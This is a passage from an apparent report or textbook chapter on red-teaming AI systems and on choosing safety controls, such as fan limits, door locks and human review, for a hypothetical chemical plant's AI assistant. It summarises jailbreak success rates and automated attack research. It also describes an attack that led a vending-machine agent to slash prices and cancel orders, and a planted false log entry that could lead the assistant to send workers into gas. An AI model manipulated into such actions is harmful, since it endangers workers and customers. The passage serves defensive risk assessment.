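In red teaming, as AI developers use the term, people or programs act as attackers and search for failures. A round starts with a threat model and a goal, such as getting the assistant to report that hall B is clear when it isn't. The tester makes an attempt, a person or program judges whether it worked, and the tester uses the assistant's response to choose the next attempt.

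A tester who finds one success and rewords it 50 times has a long list but has searched very little. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, therefore required their program to find attacks that differed from one another and to cover several categories of failure. They define coverage for k categories as

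coverage = (categories with at least one failure scored above a set threshold) / k

Wei and colleagues used six categories, including data theft and inappropriate use of tools, and tested an open-weight model, GPT-OSS-20B. With the same number of queries, their program found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities, compared with 23 for an earlier automated method, 18 for attacks built from templates, and 12 for human experts. They classed 12 of their program's 47 as novel attack patterns.

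Their program reached full coverage, but only of categories they had chosen themselves. Under the formula, a category in which the model resists every attack also lowers the score just as much as one that nobody tested. The plant should record separately which rows of its threat model the testers tried and which of those produced a failure.

Coverage also affects how a success rate should be interpreted. *AutoPI* (2026) points out that a target has to resist every technique, because one successful technique is enough to break it. Suppose two red teams each succeed in 30 percent of their attempts, one with a single technique and the other with 15. One good fix could reduce the first team's rate to zero but hardly affect the second's. *AutoPI* therefore recommends reporting coverage beside the success rate. It describes an earlier automated system in which two of seven strategies supplied about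 80 percent of the stored examples.

A finding shows that a failure is possible under the test conditions, but not how often it happens, because the tester chose the inputs. *CART* (2026), which describes a program that uses each result to choose its next test, states that its findings "do not estimate failure rates in real deployment". The Good-Turing estimate and the 3 / n limit don't apply here because both need a sample that resembles ordinary use.

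If the testers find nothing, the plant has learned only that these people, with this access and this much time, did not succeed. Such a result is most useful when reported with the effort spent. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, reports effort in dollars. For two of four leading models, its testers found no universal jailbreak (one that works across a range of harmful requests) below an estimated cost of $14,000. The plant might report "two testers, five days, contractor's access, no success", which would give a manager far more information than "secure".

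Such a result also goes out of date as attackers improve. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have beaten the most difficult simulated network that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built to test hacking ability. If two people found nothing in five days in 2025, that is weak evidence about what an attacker using such models would find.

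### What automated red teams find

OpenAI's GPT-Red is the largest published attempt to automate the search for failures. Wallace and colleagues trained it alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red was rewarded when an attack worked within the rules of the threat model, and a defender was rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

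In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Using many defenders with different strengths reduced this problem. Attacks developed for one of nine models did not always work on the other eight. The plant therefore can't assume that a test of a similar model covers its own.

Attackers also do better when they can learn from earlier attempts. In a separate comparison with the same number of queries, an attacking model that revised its attempt after each response succeeded more often than one that made independent attempts. This is the main reason a fixed set of test questions underestimates what a determined person can do.

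The researchers compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a public competition in which humans had attacked AI systems through the material those systems read. OpenAI's summary of the work, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of scenarios and the humans in 13 percent. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

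GPT-Red also succeeded against a working system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. If the supplier sells the plant's assistant to other companies, an attacker might practise on it elsewhere first, so the plant shouldn't count on noticing the failed attempts.

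OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, with results that depend heavily on the test:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Result |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-Red's attacks through the user's own messages | 0.05 percent succeeded |
| GPT-Red's attacks in the competition scenarios | Fewer than 4 percent succeeded |
| Strong attacks, scenarios and types of task kept out of training | The model resisted more than 50 percent in every set and 89 percent in the best |

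The lowest failure rate on any set kept out of training was 11 percent, 220 times the figure in the first row. The gap is partly due to the researchers deliberately saving difficult attacks for the last test. But it also fits a finding from work on jailbreaks, which *AutoPI* reports, that training against attacks protects least against attacks unlike those in the training, and attackers have every reason to look for these.

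*CART* found more failures than replaying fixed tests did, for every model where it could compare the two. The difference was largest for systems that take actions, where a failure may occur in a tool call and never appear in the final answer. So the plant's testers should check the commands sent to the fans as well as the messages sent to the phones.

### How often skilled attackers succeed

*Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an update to the International AI Safety Report, concluded that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. It also cites a study that collected over 60,000 successful prompt injections from the public. Success rates had been falling, but slowly. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the full report of February 2026 still found that such attackers can often bypass current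 defences.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from AISI records that the institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, although its experts need more and more time to find them for some models and kinds of request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reports that the time the institute took to find a jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months for some models.

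More recent tests suggest further but uneven progress. In FAR.AI's tests of July 2026, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. The cost of breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that one attempt to get help with chemical weapons would succeed at 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Gemini 4 Neon.

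These are low figures for one attempt, but an attacker can make many. If each attempt had the same independent chance p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^n

The chance of at least one success reaches one half after about 50 attempts if each has a 1.4 percent chance of succeeding, and after about 12 if each has a 5.7 percent chance. These figures are only a rough guide, because some requests may never succeed however often someone repeats them, which would lower the true chance, and an attacker who learns from each refusal would raise it.

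The plant may be worse protected than these figures suggest. Davies reports that getting help with biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content, and attributes gains in safety to engineering investment. Developers have invested in keeping models from helping with weapons, but probably not in keeping them from wrongly telling a maintenance worker that a hall is free of solvent vapour, so the ten-minute figure may be the better guide. Davies also found that models' general ability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in their resistance to jailbreaks, so buying a more capable model is not in itself a security measure.

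### Khlaaf's objection to borrowing from security

Khlaaf, who proposed the operational design domain for AI in a 2023 paper, argued there that AI developers were using security methods for safety work, which those methods were not designed to do. Safety work aims to stop a system from harming the people and things around it, while security work aims to protect the system from the people and conditions around it. A threat model alone would miss the hall B case, because nobody attacked anything.

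Khlaaf also criticised threat-scoring frameworks such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws in software, because their scores are subjective and they rate individual vulnerabilities without modelling threats to the design as a whole. Developers have kept the idea of scoring threats. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to grade jailbreaks in the style of CVSS by the capability they give an attacker, their scope and how easy they are to use. This could help a developer decide which of 20 jailbreaks to fix first. The plant could not use the grades to determine whether any of the jailbreaks could send a worker into gas, because that depends on the halls and the fans.

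Khlaaf's third complaint concerns the term "red teaming". In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers use the term for probing a model for harmful outputs and then updating the model. She would call this boundary or stress testing, and warns that the borrowed name can give a false sense of assurance. At the plant, testers can learn how the model responds by typing hostile messages into a copy of the assistant. But to learn whether the control room would notice a false fault report, and how quickly, someone has to place one in the real log on a day when the halls are empty and the safety manager knows about the test.

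Khlaaf accepts that attackers can manipulate a model into causing harm. She suggests keeping security methods but placing the threat model inside a wider safety assessment, where a threat counts as one kind of hazard. This approach suits the assistant well, because an outsider who writes in the log attacks the system, and the system then harms a worker. The plant therefore has to trace the whole sequence from attack to harm. Her objection applies most strongly to a company that assesses only security.

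### Why keep a list of known attacks

Lists of known attacks are useful despite Ranum's criticism, because most people who misuse a system are not skilled or patient. In the opening example, with five of 100 weaknesses still open, someone who gives up after five tries has only about a 23 percent chance of success. With all 100 open, the same person would succeed on the first try.

*Security Stress Test* (2026), also from FAR.AI, reports that a publicly available jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attackers got past the new model's safeguards in 98 to 100 percent of attempts, depending on the subject. Testing the new model against that jailbreak before release would have revealed the problem.

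A list also makes it possible to test a fix. *GPT-5.6*, OpenAI's safety documentation for that model, describes reproducing each reported jailbreak, adding a safeguard and then testing the jailbreak again. OpenAI also searches for universal jailbreaks automatically, and the same document reports over 700,000 hours of processor time spent on this. Retesting can measure how much a fix helps. According to the company's summary of GPT-Red, one class of attack succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, so the fix worked but did not remove the weakness completely.

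Fixed sets of attacks are also useful for comparing models. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that includes a test with common attack techniques and leaves more sophisticated ones for later versions. The index also gives credit for answering harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get the highest score. The plant should include harmless messages in its own set too.

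Any fixed set of attacks is weak because a supplier can train a model to pass it. *CART* suggests treating the set as a growing record that testers use to retest past failures and search for new forms of them. If the plant has 60 recorded attacks (an invented number), a program can run them all after each update from the supplier, before the new version sends any messages to workers. Human testers can then spend their time on attacks not among the 60.

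## Choosing controls by the hierarchy

Once the plant's team has listed the hazards and searched for attacks, it chooses controls. Safety professionals usually work through the hierarchy of controls from the top and move down a level only when the one above is impossible or insufficient. For the assistant, the team also has to consider how much each control requires it to know about a failure before the control can work against that failure.

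### The five levels

NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, guidance from the US research institute for workplace safety, describes five levels of control. The examples below are for the worker at the open solvent tank.

| Level | Example | What the worker must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elimination | Buy parts that arrive clean, and remove the tank | Nothing |
| Substitution | Clean with water and detergent | Nothing |
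| Engineering controls | Fit an extraction hood that starts when the lid opens | Almost nothing |
| Administrative controls | Train her and limit her to an hour a day at the tank | Follow the rules every day |
| Personal protective equipment | Give her gloves and a respirator | Wear them correctly every time |

The last column shows the reason for the order. The upper three levels protect her without her having to do much, while the lower two fail if she forgets, hurries or never understood the rule. Suppose she remembers her respirator 99 times out of 100 and does the job 50 times a year (both figures are invented). The chance that she forgets at least once in the year is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 percent. A hood can also break down, but an alarm can signal that, whereas a forgotten respirator goes unnoticed unless someone is watching.

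According to NIOSH, the best engineering controls are part of the original design, block the hazard at its source, need little action from users, prevent users from interfering with them, and don't make the work harder. The last two are related, because a worker has a reason to prop open a hood that gets in her way.

The hierarchy is an order of preference, so a workplace can use several levels at once. Johnson (2024), in *The Hierarchy of Controls as a Risk Management Tool*, recommends combining controls when a workplace cannot design out the hazard, for example because the need is urgent. Under NIOSH's guidance, employers must also provide protective equipment while they develop better controls.

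### How good the evidence is

Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of 120 interventions in *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (2022). Sixteen were randomised trials, 30 were controlled before-and-after comparisons, and 54 took repeated measurements over time. Engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches did.

The Campbell Collaboration's summary of the review, *Occupational safety interventions directed at the group or organisational level*, adds that engineering controls worked especially well when workers did not have to decide to use them, and that safety training was ineffective without other measures. Both findings fit the usual explanation for the hierarchy.

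But the review counted elimination and substitution as engineering controls, so it supports ranking physical changes above training but can't show that elimination works better than a good guard. The evidence on administrative controls was limited, and only about a third of the studies were high quality. The search also ended in July 2015, long before anyone installed an assistant like the plant's.

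Other reviewers are more critical of the research. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025) found that systematic reviews of workplace safety measures are few, narrow and uneven in quality. In *What is a safety ‘control’?*, a 2026 systematic review, Raheemy, Sherratt and Hallowell found no agreed definition of a control and concluded that the hierarchy rests more on professional consensus than on empirical evidence. That conclusion is compatible with the 2022 review, because good evidence for a broad division between physical and behavioural measures is not evidence for five separate ranks.

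In *The relationship between pre-construction decision-making and the effectiveness of risk control*, Lingard, Saunders and colleagues (2015) followed 43 pieces of work, such as a roof or a foundation, on 23 construction projects in the United States, Australia and New Zealand. They used 288 interviews to find out who had decided what, and when. They scored each control from 1 for protective equipment to 5 for elimination, with 0 for no control, and averaged the scores for each piece of work. The concrete columns of a train station averaged 4.63, and traffic management during a bridge reconstruction averaged 1.73.

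Projects that chose a larger share of their controls before construction began tended to score higher. The correlation was 0.737, so timing statistically accounts for about 54 percent of the variation in scores (0.737 squared). This makes sense because a designer can still move a pipe to ground level, while a site manager who finds it ten metres up can do little more than provide harnesses.

The study measured success by the hierarchy, not by injuries, so it can't be evidence that the hierarchy is right. The correlation also pools projects from Australia and New Zealand, which averaged 3.69, with American projects, which averaged 2.48. Australian law requires designers to consider safety, while American law does not. If the Australian project teams also made their decisions earlier, some of the correlation may reflect differences between the countries other than timing.

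The plant still has good reason to decide early whether to connect the assistant to the fans. Leaving out the connection costs nothing before the plant signs the contract. A year later, the heating budget may depend on it, and the team will probably settle for a rule or a warning. Lingard and colleagues cite a similar pattern in construction, where many safety changes to a design are modest additions, such as anchor points for harnesses, that leave people working at height.

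### Controls for failures nobody has named

Failure-specific controls work only against a failure that someone has described in advance, such as a filter that blocks messages about entering tanks or a poster that warns workers about one known mistake. A general control limits the harm from a failure whatever its cause. For example, the plant could use no model, use a weaker one, give the model fewer permissions, or install a physical interlock, such as a lock that holds a door shut while there is gas behind it.

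The hierarchy mostly ranks controls by how little they depend on people, which is separate from whether they depend on someone anticipating the failure. A respirator is at the bottom, yet it protects a worker from vapour whether the assistant misread a sensor, misunderstood a Polish message or obeyed an attacker. A software filter needs no help from the worker, but it misses every dangerous message that its author didn't imagine.

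| | Works without the worker's help | Depends on the worker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Needs the failure named in advance | A filter for messages about tanks | A poster saying that the assistant can mistake gas for a sensor fault |
| Works whatever the failure | A minimum fan speed | A respirator |

The team knows nearly all the ways a solvent tank can fail, so it can concentrate on the columns of this table. Its list of the assistant's failures is probably much less complete, so for the assistant the rows matter at least as much as the columns.

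A rough calculation shows when a general control is the better choice. Let k be the share of all expected harm that comes from the failures a specific control covers, and e the fraction of that harm it prevents. Let c be the share of all expected harm that passes through the route a general control restricts, and g the fraction of that harm it prevents. The general control prevents more harm when

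g × c > e × k

All the figures in the next table are invented.

| Control | Share of harm it covers | Fraction of that prevented | Total prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filter for every dangerous message on the list | 50 percent | 90 percent | 45 percent |
| Hall doors that only the control room can unlock | 60 percent | 95 percent | 57 percent |
| Minimum fan speed | 20 percent | 50 percent | 10 percent |

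The filter's weakness is that it depends on k, and so on how complete the list is. If the listed messages account for only 20 percent of the harm, the filter prevents 18 percent, while the figures for the doors and the fans stay the same. The fans rank last in either case because most of the harm in this example doesn't pass through them. A general control is therefore not automatically better. The plant can also use all three.

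The advantage grows if someone is attacking the system. An attacker can keep rewording a message to avoid whatever the filter covers. He will also look for ways around the locked doors, but he has few to try because the assistant can act only through 60 phones and 12 fans.

General controls still require a list, but of the routes by which the assistant could hurt someone. The team can write most of it by reading the assistant's permissions. Messages to workers' phones take more thought, because a worker who receives one might open a valve, enter a hall or stay where she is.

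### What a minimum airflow can and cannot do

The plant's current half-speed program depends on the same gas sensors as the assistant. A stronger version would set the minimum in the fan's own speed controller, so that the fan could never run slower, whatever the sensors read. In hall C this would waste no heat, because there is no reason for the assistant to run the fan below half speed.

Suppose vapour enters a hall at a steady rate G and spreads evenly, and the fans replace the air at a rate Q. The concentration settles at

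C = G / Q

In this invented example, the leak releases 0.03 cubic metres of vapour a minute, the full airflow is 1,000 cubic metres a minute, and airflow is proportional to fan speed.

| Speed the assistant sets | Vapour without the minimum | Vapour with the minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 30 parts per million | 30 parts per million |
| Half | 60 | 60 |
| 5 percent, sent instead of 50 | 600 | 60 |
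| Off | Keeps rising | 60 |

With the minimum in place, the assistant can at most double the concentration that full ventilation would give, to 60 parts per million. This limit is the same whether the assistant chose the speed because of a misplaced decimal point, a false log entry or an attack, so nobody has to know the cause to calculate it.

But the minimum applies only to Q. If the leak is ten times larger, the vapour reaches 600 parts per million at half speed and 300 even at full speed. If the assistant tells an operator to open the wrong valve, G increases, and the fan controller cannot affect G. The minimum would not have stopped the two workers from walking into gas in hall B, although more air might have thinned the vapour they breathed. It also does not reduce the stress of taking orders from a phone.

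The minimum also controls only the fan's speed, and a blocked duct can hold back the air even when the fan turns at the right speed. *Planning for Mistakes* describes a doer-checker arrangement, in which one component acts and another checks the result. In its example, a model controls a train's speed, and a separate safety controller brakes if a motion sensor shows the train leaning dangerously in a curve. The controller doesn't need to judge the model's commands. At the plant, a flow meter in the duct could start a spare fan whenever too little air is moving.

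In the hall B case, the workers entered through the door, so the plant needs a control there. A lock that stays shut while any sensor in the hall reads high would have kept them out, whatever message they received on their phones. The door must always open from the inside so that nobody is trapped.

But the workers' job was to replace a sensor with a high reading. If the lock makes that impossible, someone will eventually wedge the door open. The control room therefore needs a way to release the lock, and the operator should take a reading from a separate gas sensor before doing so. The lock also gives no protection if the hall's sensors wrongly read zero, so workers should still carry their own gas meters.

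### Mapping the levels to machine learning

The same five levels can be applied to the assistant, though some controls are hard to place.

| Level | For the assistant | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elimination | Use no model for a task | The solvent remains |
| Substitution | Use fixed rules, a weaker model, or a model trained on safer data | The replacement may make other mistakes |
| Engineering controls | Fan limits, door locks, no connection to the valves | Output filters fit here only loosely, because they miss failures nobody named |
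| Administrative controls | Staff training, approval by an operator, written instructions for the model | People and models may not follow instructions |
| Personal protective equipment | Respirators | Software has no convincing equivalent |

The first row depends on what the team wants to eliminate. Removing the assistant removes only the risk it adds. Replacing the solvent with water and detergent would make thousands of possible bad messages nearly harmless, including ones that nobody has imagined. The best control for an unpredictable program may therefore be a change outside the software. Replacing the solvent may not be feasible because the plant handles it by the tonne, but keeping less of it in each hall would help in the same way.

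Sadowski, whose framework links trained algorithms to familiar workplace hazards, argues that assessors should not neglect elimination. His example is a ventilation system that uses machine vision to detect when someone enters a restricted area, then increases the airflow or shuts off dangerous machinery. He asks whether a laser curtain or a door with a switch might be safer than machine vision. He also suspects that some companies use an algorithm for its "cool factor" when it improves neither productivity nor safety.

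The door switch already proposed for hall C is a replacement of this kind, because the fans would no longer depend on the assistant's guess from the shift log. The switch can also fail. Its contact can stick, or a wire can break. An electrician should connect it so that a broken wire also sets the fans to full speed. The switch detects the door opening but not how many people are inside, so the fans must not slow down when two people go in and only one comes out. They should stay at full speed until someone has checked that the hall is empty and pressed a reset button.

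The main benefit of replacing a model with a simple device is that engineers can list most of the ways the device can fail, which they can't do for the model. For a switch, a competent engineer can write this list in an afternoon. This benefit remains even if the device fails more often than the model does.

The plant can't apply controls at some levels of the hierarchy. Sadowski separates controls that an employer can apply by changing how people work from those that only the software's developer can apply. A plant that rents its model can't retrain it or choose its training data, though it can ask the supplier to test the model under the plant's own conditions. It can apply locks, fan limits and permissions itself from the first day.

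### Whether safety training is an engineering control

Researchers disagree about where training a model to refuse dangerous requests and follow instructions fits in the traditional hierarchy of controls. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, Varshney (2016) took four strategies from engineering and linked each to machine learning: inherently safe design (models that people can interpret), safety reserves (goals beyond average accuracy), safe failure (human help with difficult or rare cases) and procedural safeguards (well-designed user interfaces). On this view, the inherently safe choice is a model whose reasoning an engineer can inspect, and today's large language models do not meet that standard.

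*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) starts from a three-step order used in product safety: inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. It compares filtering the training data to inherently safe design, because a model can't easily use knowledge it never acquired. It classes further training, and "unlearning" methods that suppress harmful abilities, as engineering controls on the model.

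The paper gives reasons to doubt that filtering and unlearning are as dependable as their places in the hierarchy suggest. Early evidence indicates that filtering can remove knowledge of complex scientific subjects fairly robustly, but not simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Unlearning suppresses harmful abilities in most situations, but a determined user can easily restore them with clever prompts or more training. Filtering would also do little for the plant, because its assistant needs information about gas, sensors and solvents. The dangerous message in hall B was an ordinary maintenance instruction that contained no forbidden knowledge.

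Safety training could arguably fit at three levels of the hierarchy. It could count as substitution, because the developer replaces a more dangerous model with a less dangerous one before anyone uses it. It could count as an engineering control, because it works without any effort by the worker. Or it could be closer to an administrative control, because, like training a person, it makes the dangerous output less likely but still possible.

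Safety training only partly fits NIOSH's description of a good engineering control. It is part of the original product and needs no action from the user, but successful jailbreaks show that it doesn't reliably prevent users from interfering with it. It therefore behaves much like an engineering control for ordinary requests, but is closer to a rule when someone is trying to get round it. A machine guard that a determined person could sometimes open would be unacceptable, yet some attempts at one class of attack still succeeded after OpenAI trained a model against it.

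If a failure could kill someone, the team should treat safety training as a rule that the model usually follows and add a control outside the model. If the failure would only produce a rude or confusing message, the training may be enough.

Monitoring is also easy to rank too high. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that it mainly detects problems and reports them, so it reduces risk only if someone responds in time. Suppose a second program flags the message that sends two workers into hall B, but the workers reach the hall in four minutes and an operator reads the alert after five. The alert comes too late to prevent the accident. If the program instead holds the message until the operator has decided, it acts as a barrier, but only against messages it recognises as suspicious.

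The team can also choose which decisions to give the model. *Planning for Mistakes* recommends actions that people can undo, such as a thermostat setting. A fan speed is easy to change back, but changing it back doesn't undo the exposure if someone has already breathed the vapour. Scheduling next week's sensor repairs is a safer task for the assistant than sending people to do them now.

### The order in EU law

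Article 9(5) of the AI Act, as reproduced by AI Act Explorer, lists three types of measures that a provider must ensure. The draft European standard for applying Article 9, prEN 18228, has a clause called "Hierarchy of risk control". *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), an article from the German engineering association VDE, describes that hierarchy as having three stages. The table shows them beside the workplace order.

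| Workplace hierarchy | Article 9(5) | Draft standard, according to VDE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elimination and substitution | (a) Eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible | Inherently safe design |
| Engineering controls | (b) Where appropriate, mitigate and control risks that cannot be eliminated | Protective measures |
| Administrative controls and protective equipment | (c) Give deployers information and, where appropriate, training | User information and training |

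The rows match only approximately. A fan limit built into the product, for example, could fall under (a) or (b).

VDE states that Article 9 sets no order of priority and that the standard supplies one. The first claim is partly right. The article does not require providers to exhaust one type of measure before trying another, and it treats "elimination or reduction" as a single item, so it does not rank removing a risk above reducing it. But item (b) covers risks "that cannot be eliminated", which suggests that a provider should try elimination before relying on a guard. Under either reading, a provider that only printed a warning about a fault it could have fixed in the design would have trouble defending that choice.

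VDE published its description in February 2026, three months before the version of the draft that went out for comment, so details may have changed. The three stages are probably familiar to people in product safety, since CEN-CENELEC bases the draft on established principles from that field.

Item (a) also differs on cost from Britain's "reasonably practicable" test, which lets employers weigh the cost of a measure. Item (a) requires what is technically feasible, which seems stricter because an expensive measure can still be feasible. Paragraph 3 softens this by limiting the whole article to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce.

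A more important difference for unknown failures is that item (a) applies to risks that the provider has "identified and evaluated". The article also calls for "targeted" measures. A provider could satisfy much of this with one filter for each listed failure. The text does not rule out a general control instead, because a limit on fan speed also addresses the listed risk of a wrong fan speed. The same limit covers unlisted causes without extra work. The provider must also judge the overall residual risk acceptable, which is harder if every control depends on the list.

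The EU rules are written for the company that provides the system. That company can limit what its product does, but it can't fit locks to the plant's doors or replace the plant's solvent, so the plant would still need the workplace hierarchy even if the company complied fully with Article 9.

### New hazards and lost benefits

A substitute can introduce new hazards. NIOSH tells employers to compare the new risks with the old ones and to consider how the substitute will combine with other substances in the workplace. For example, a less flammable solvent might be more toxic, or might react with something already in the drain.

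For the same reason, a weaker model is a doubtful substitute. It may be less able to break into other computers or help an attacker plan something complicated, which makes it safer when the danger comes from ability. But the hall B case was a mistake, and a weaker model may well make more mistakes, such as misreading abbreviations or losing track of a long log. The plant should run both models on the same past shifts before it assumes the weaker one is safer. Fixed rules avoid some of this uncertainty, but they can also be wrong, and they can't interpret a worker's typed report of a strange smell.

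General controls can have side effects too. Fans running at full speed may blow gas into the yard, and a locked door can delay a rescuer. The team should analyze each new control the same way it analyzed the original equipment.

Another drawback of elimination is that it removes the assistant's benefits. The assistant may detect a slow rise in several sensor readings before a tired operator would, and warn 60 people at once. If it prevents two poisonings a year and causes one (invented figures), removing it would leave the workers worse off.

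This objection is strong against removing the whole system, but the plant can consider each function separately. The early warnings may save lives, so the plant should keep them. Slowing the fans in hall C saves only heat, and a door switch with a timer could save much of that heat. Sending people into halls saves a supervisor a few minutes. The plant could therefore remove the assistant's control of the fans and its power to send people into halls, and keep most of the benefit. Under Sadowski's test, elimination is an option when the algorithm isn't necessary or performs no better than ordinary software or people. The plant can apply this test to each permission before granting it.

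The comparison should include the best alternative as well as the plant as it was before. A conventional gas alarm can also warn 60 people at once, so the assistant's benefit is only what it adds to such an alarm, such as telling each worker which exit to use.

### Human review

Companies often respond to an unreliable model by having a person approve its output. This is an administrative control in the workplace safety hierarchy, and like most controls at that level, it works only if the person pays attention.

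In the earlier invented example of 900 messages a day, an operator would have to approve one every 96 seconds, day and night. If one message in 100,000 is dangerous, operators would approve harmless messages for an average of 111 days before a dangerous one appeared. By then, each operator would have reason to trust the assistant after thousands of harmless messages, and would have hardly any experience of catching its mistakes.

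*Planning for Mistakes* warns that people who receive too many prompts become complacent and dismiss them, and that people are often bad at monitoring machines. The chapter gives no measurements, so it doesn't show how many bad messages an operator would miss. Sadowski also warns of the opposite error, where a worker overrides an algorithm that is right. For example, an operator who has just dealt with three false alarms might reject a real evacuation order.

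Even a reviewer who doesn't over-trust the model adds little protection if her information comes from the same source as the model's. An operator who checks the message about hall B against the shift log will see the same run of sensor faults that misled the assistant, so she may read the message carefully and still agree with it.

Review is more useful when it is rare and the reviewer has independent information to check against. *Planning for Mistakes* recommends prompts where a mistake would be serious and the prompts are infrequent. The plant could let routine messages through and require approval only for instructions to enter a hall, perhaps five a day (an invented number). For each one, the operator would read a separate gas sensor of a different make before unlocking the door.

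The plant can also keep the door locked by default, so that the repair is delayed if the person who approves entry is busy or doesn't answer. It can wire the lock to the separate gas sensor so that the door won't open above the gas limit, even if she approves the entry out of habit.

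## Judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Even with locked doors, gas meters and a minimum airflow, the plant's assistant could contribute to somebody's death. Residual risk is the risk that remains after controls are in place, including risk from hazards nobody has listed. Before switching the assistant on, the managers have to decide whether this risk is low enough, but the usual ways of deciding cover only listed hazards.

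### Acceptance criteria and risk matrices

An acceptance criterion is a limit on risk, which a team should set before it knows its results. HSE's 2001 document treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year as roughly the most a worker should face, and 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, the employer has to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) describes ALARP as requiring the overall risk to be below some target and the operator to reduce it further by any reasonably practicable means.

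British employers can reject a safety measure if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a second gas sensor at the door of hall B costs $2,000 a year and prevents one death in 10,000 years, and the plant values preventing a death at $10 million (all figures are invented). The benefit is $1,000 a year. The sensor would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but a cost of twice the benefit is probably not grossly disproportionate, so the plant should install it.

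The $1,000 includes only deaths from listed hazards. If the sensor would also prevent an equal number of deaths from unlisted ones, its real benefit is $2,000. The calculation therefore undervalues general controls.

Many teams use a risk matrix instead of calculating the risk. They choose a row for likelihood and a column for severity, then read off a rating. In one invented matrix, a plant must act on a high risk before it starts operating, must reduce a medium risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and may accept a low risk.

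| | Minor injury | Serious injury | Death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than once a year | Medium | High | High |
| Once in 1 to 100 years | Low | Medium | High |
| Less than once in 100 years | Low | Low | Medium |

A matrix is quick to use and avoids the multiplication behind the risk priority number. But its result depends on severity ratings, on which competent teams can differ widely, and on how the team divides its list. Suppose the team expects that the assistant will send someone into gas and cause a death once in 50 years, which rates as high. If the team splits this entry into four causes, each leading to a death once in 200 years, all four rate as medium, and the plant no longer has to act before it starts, even though the total risk is the same.

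### What happens when the team adds up the rows

In a quantitative risk assessment (QRA), analysts estimate the risks as numbers and combine them into a total, which avoids the splitting problem. For the plant, let p be how many accidents a year a hazard causes and s the average number of deaths in each. For a list of n hazards:

total risk = p1 × s1 + p2 × s2 + … + pn × sn

Suppose the managers will accept at most 50 expected deaths per 100,000 years, or one in 2,000 years. The team's estimates, with the controls in place, are as follows (all invented):

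| Listed hazard | Expected deaths per 100,000 years |
| --- | --- |
| The assistant sends workers into gas | 5 |
| An operator opens the wrong valve on its advice | 6 |
| The fans stay at half speed during a filter change | 4 |
| A warning arrives late or not at all | 3 |
| An outsider plants a false log entry | 2 |
| Total | 20 |

The total is well within the limit, but it includes only the listed hazards. An unlisted hazard adds nothing, as if somebody had studied it and found no risk. If the team had forgotten about the valves, the total would have been 14, and the plant would have looked safer because the team had done a less thorough job.

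### Three ways to allow for missing rows

The team can add an explicit allowance for unlisted hazards. If the listed hazards' risk of 20 is a share w of the total risk, the total is 20 / w, which stays within the limit of 50 as long as w is at least 0.4. The managers can then ask whether unlisted hazards could account for more than 60 percent of the total risk.

Nobody knows w, which differs from completeness because completeness ignores severity. As a rough illustration, Suokas and Pyy judged that the usual methods would identify 55 percent of accident contributors. Using that figure for w would give a total of 36, which passes. Using their figure for management and information, 33 percent, would give 61, which fails. Multiplying the listed total also means that a team that missed the valves would add a smaller allowance as well as list a smaller total. Adding a fixed amount, such as 25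 deaths per 100,000 years, avoids this problem but is no easier to justify.

Another approach is to work out the worst that the assistant could do with the access it has. Suppose dangerous leaks occur ten times a year, and that the assistant sends two workers to the door of the affected hall every time. The separate sensor that controls the lock misses one leak in 1,000. Each worker has a 1 in 20 chance of getting no warning from her gas meter or ignoring it, and then a 1 in 5 chance of dying. A turnstile admits no more than two people. The expected number of deaths a year (from invented figures) is

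10 × 0.001 × 2 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0002

That is 20 deaths per 100,000 years, four times the team's estimate of 5 for this row. Using 20 instead brings the plant's total to 35, still within the limit. The higher figure covers every reason the assistant might send people into gas, including ones nobody has thought of. It depends only on leaks, locks, meters and people, which the plant can study with ordinary methods.

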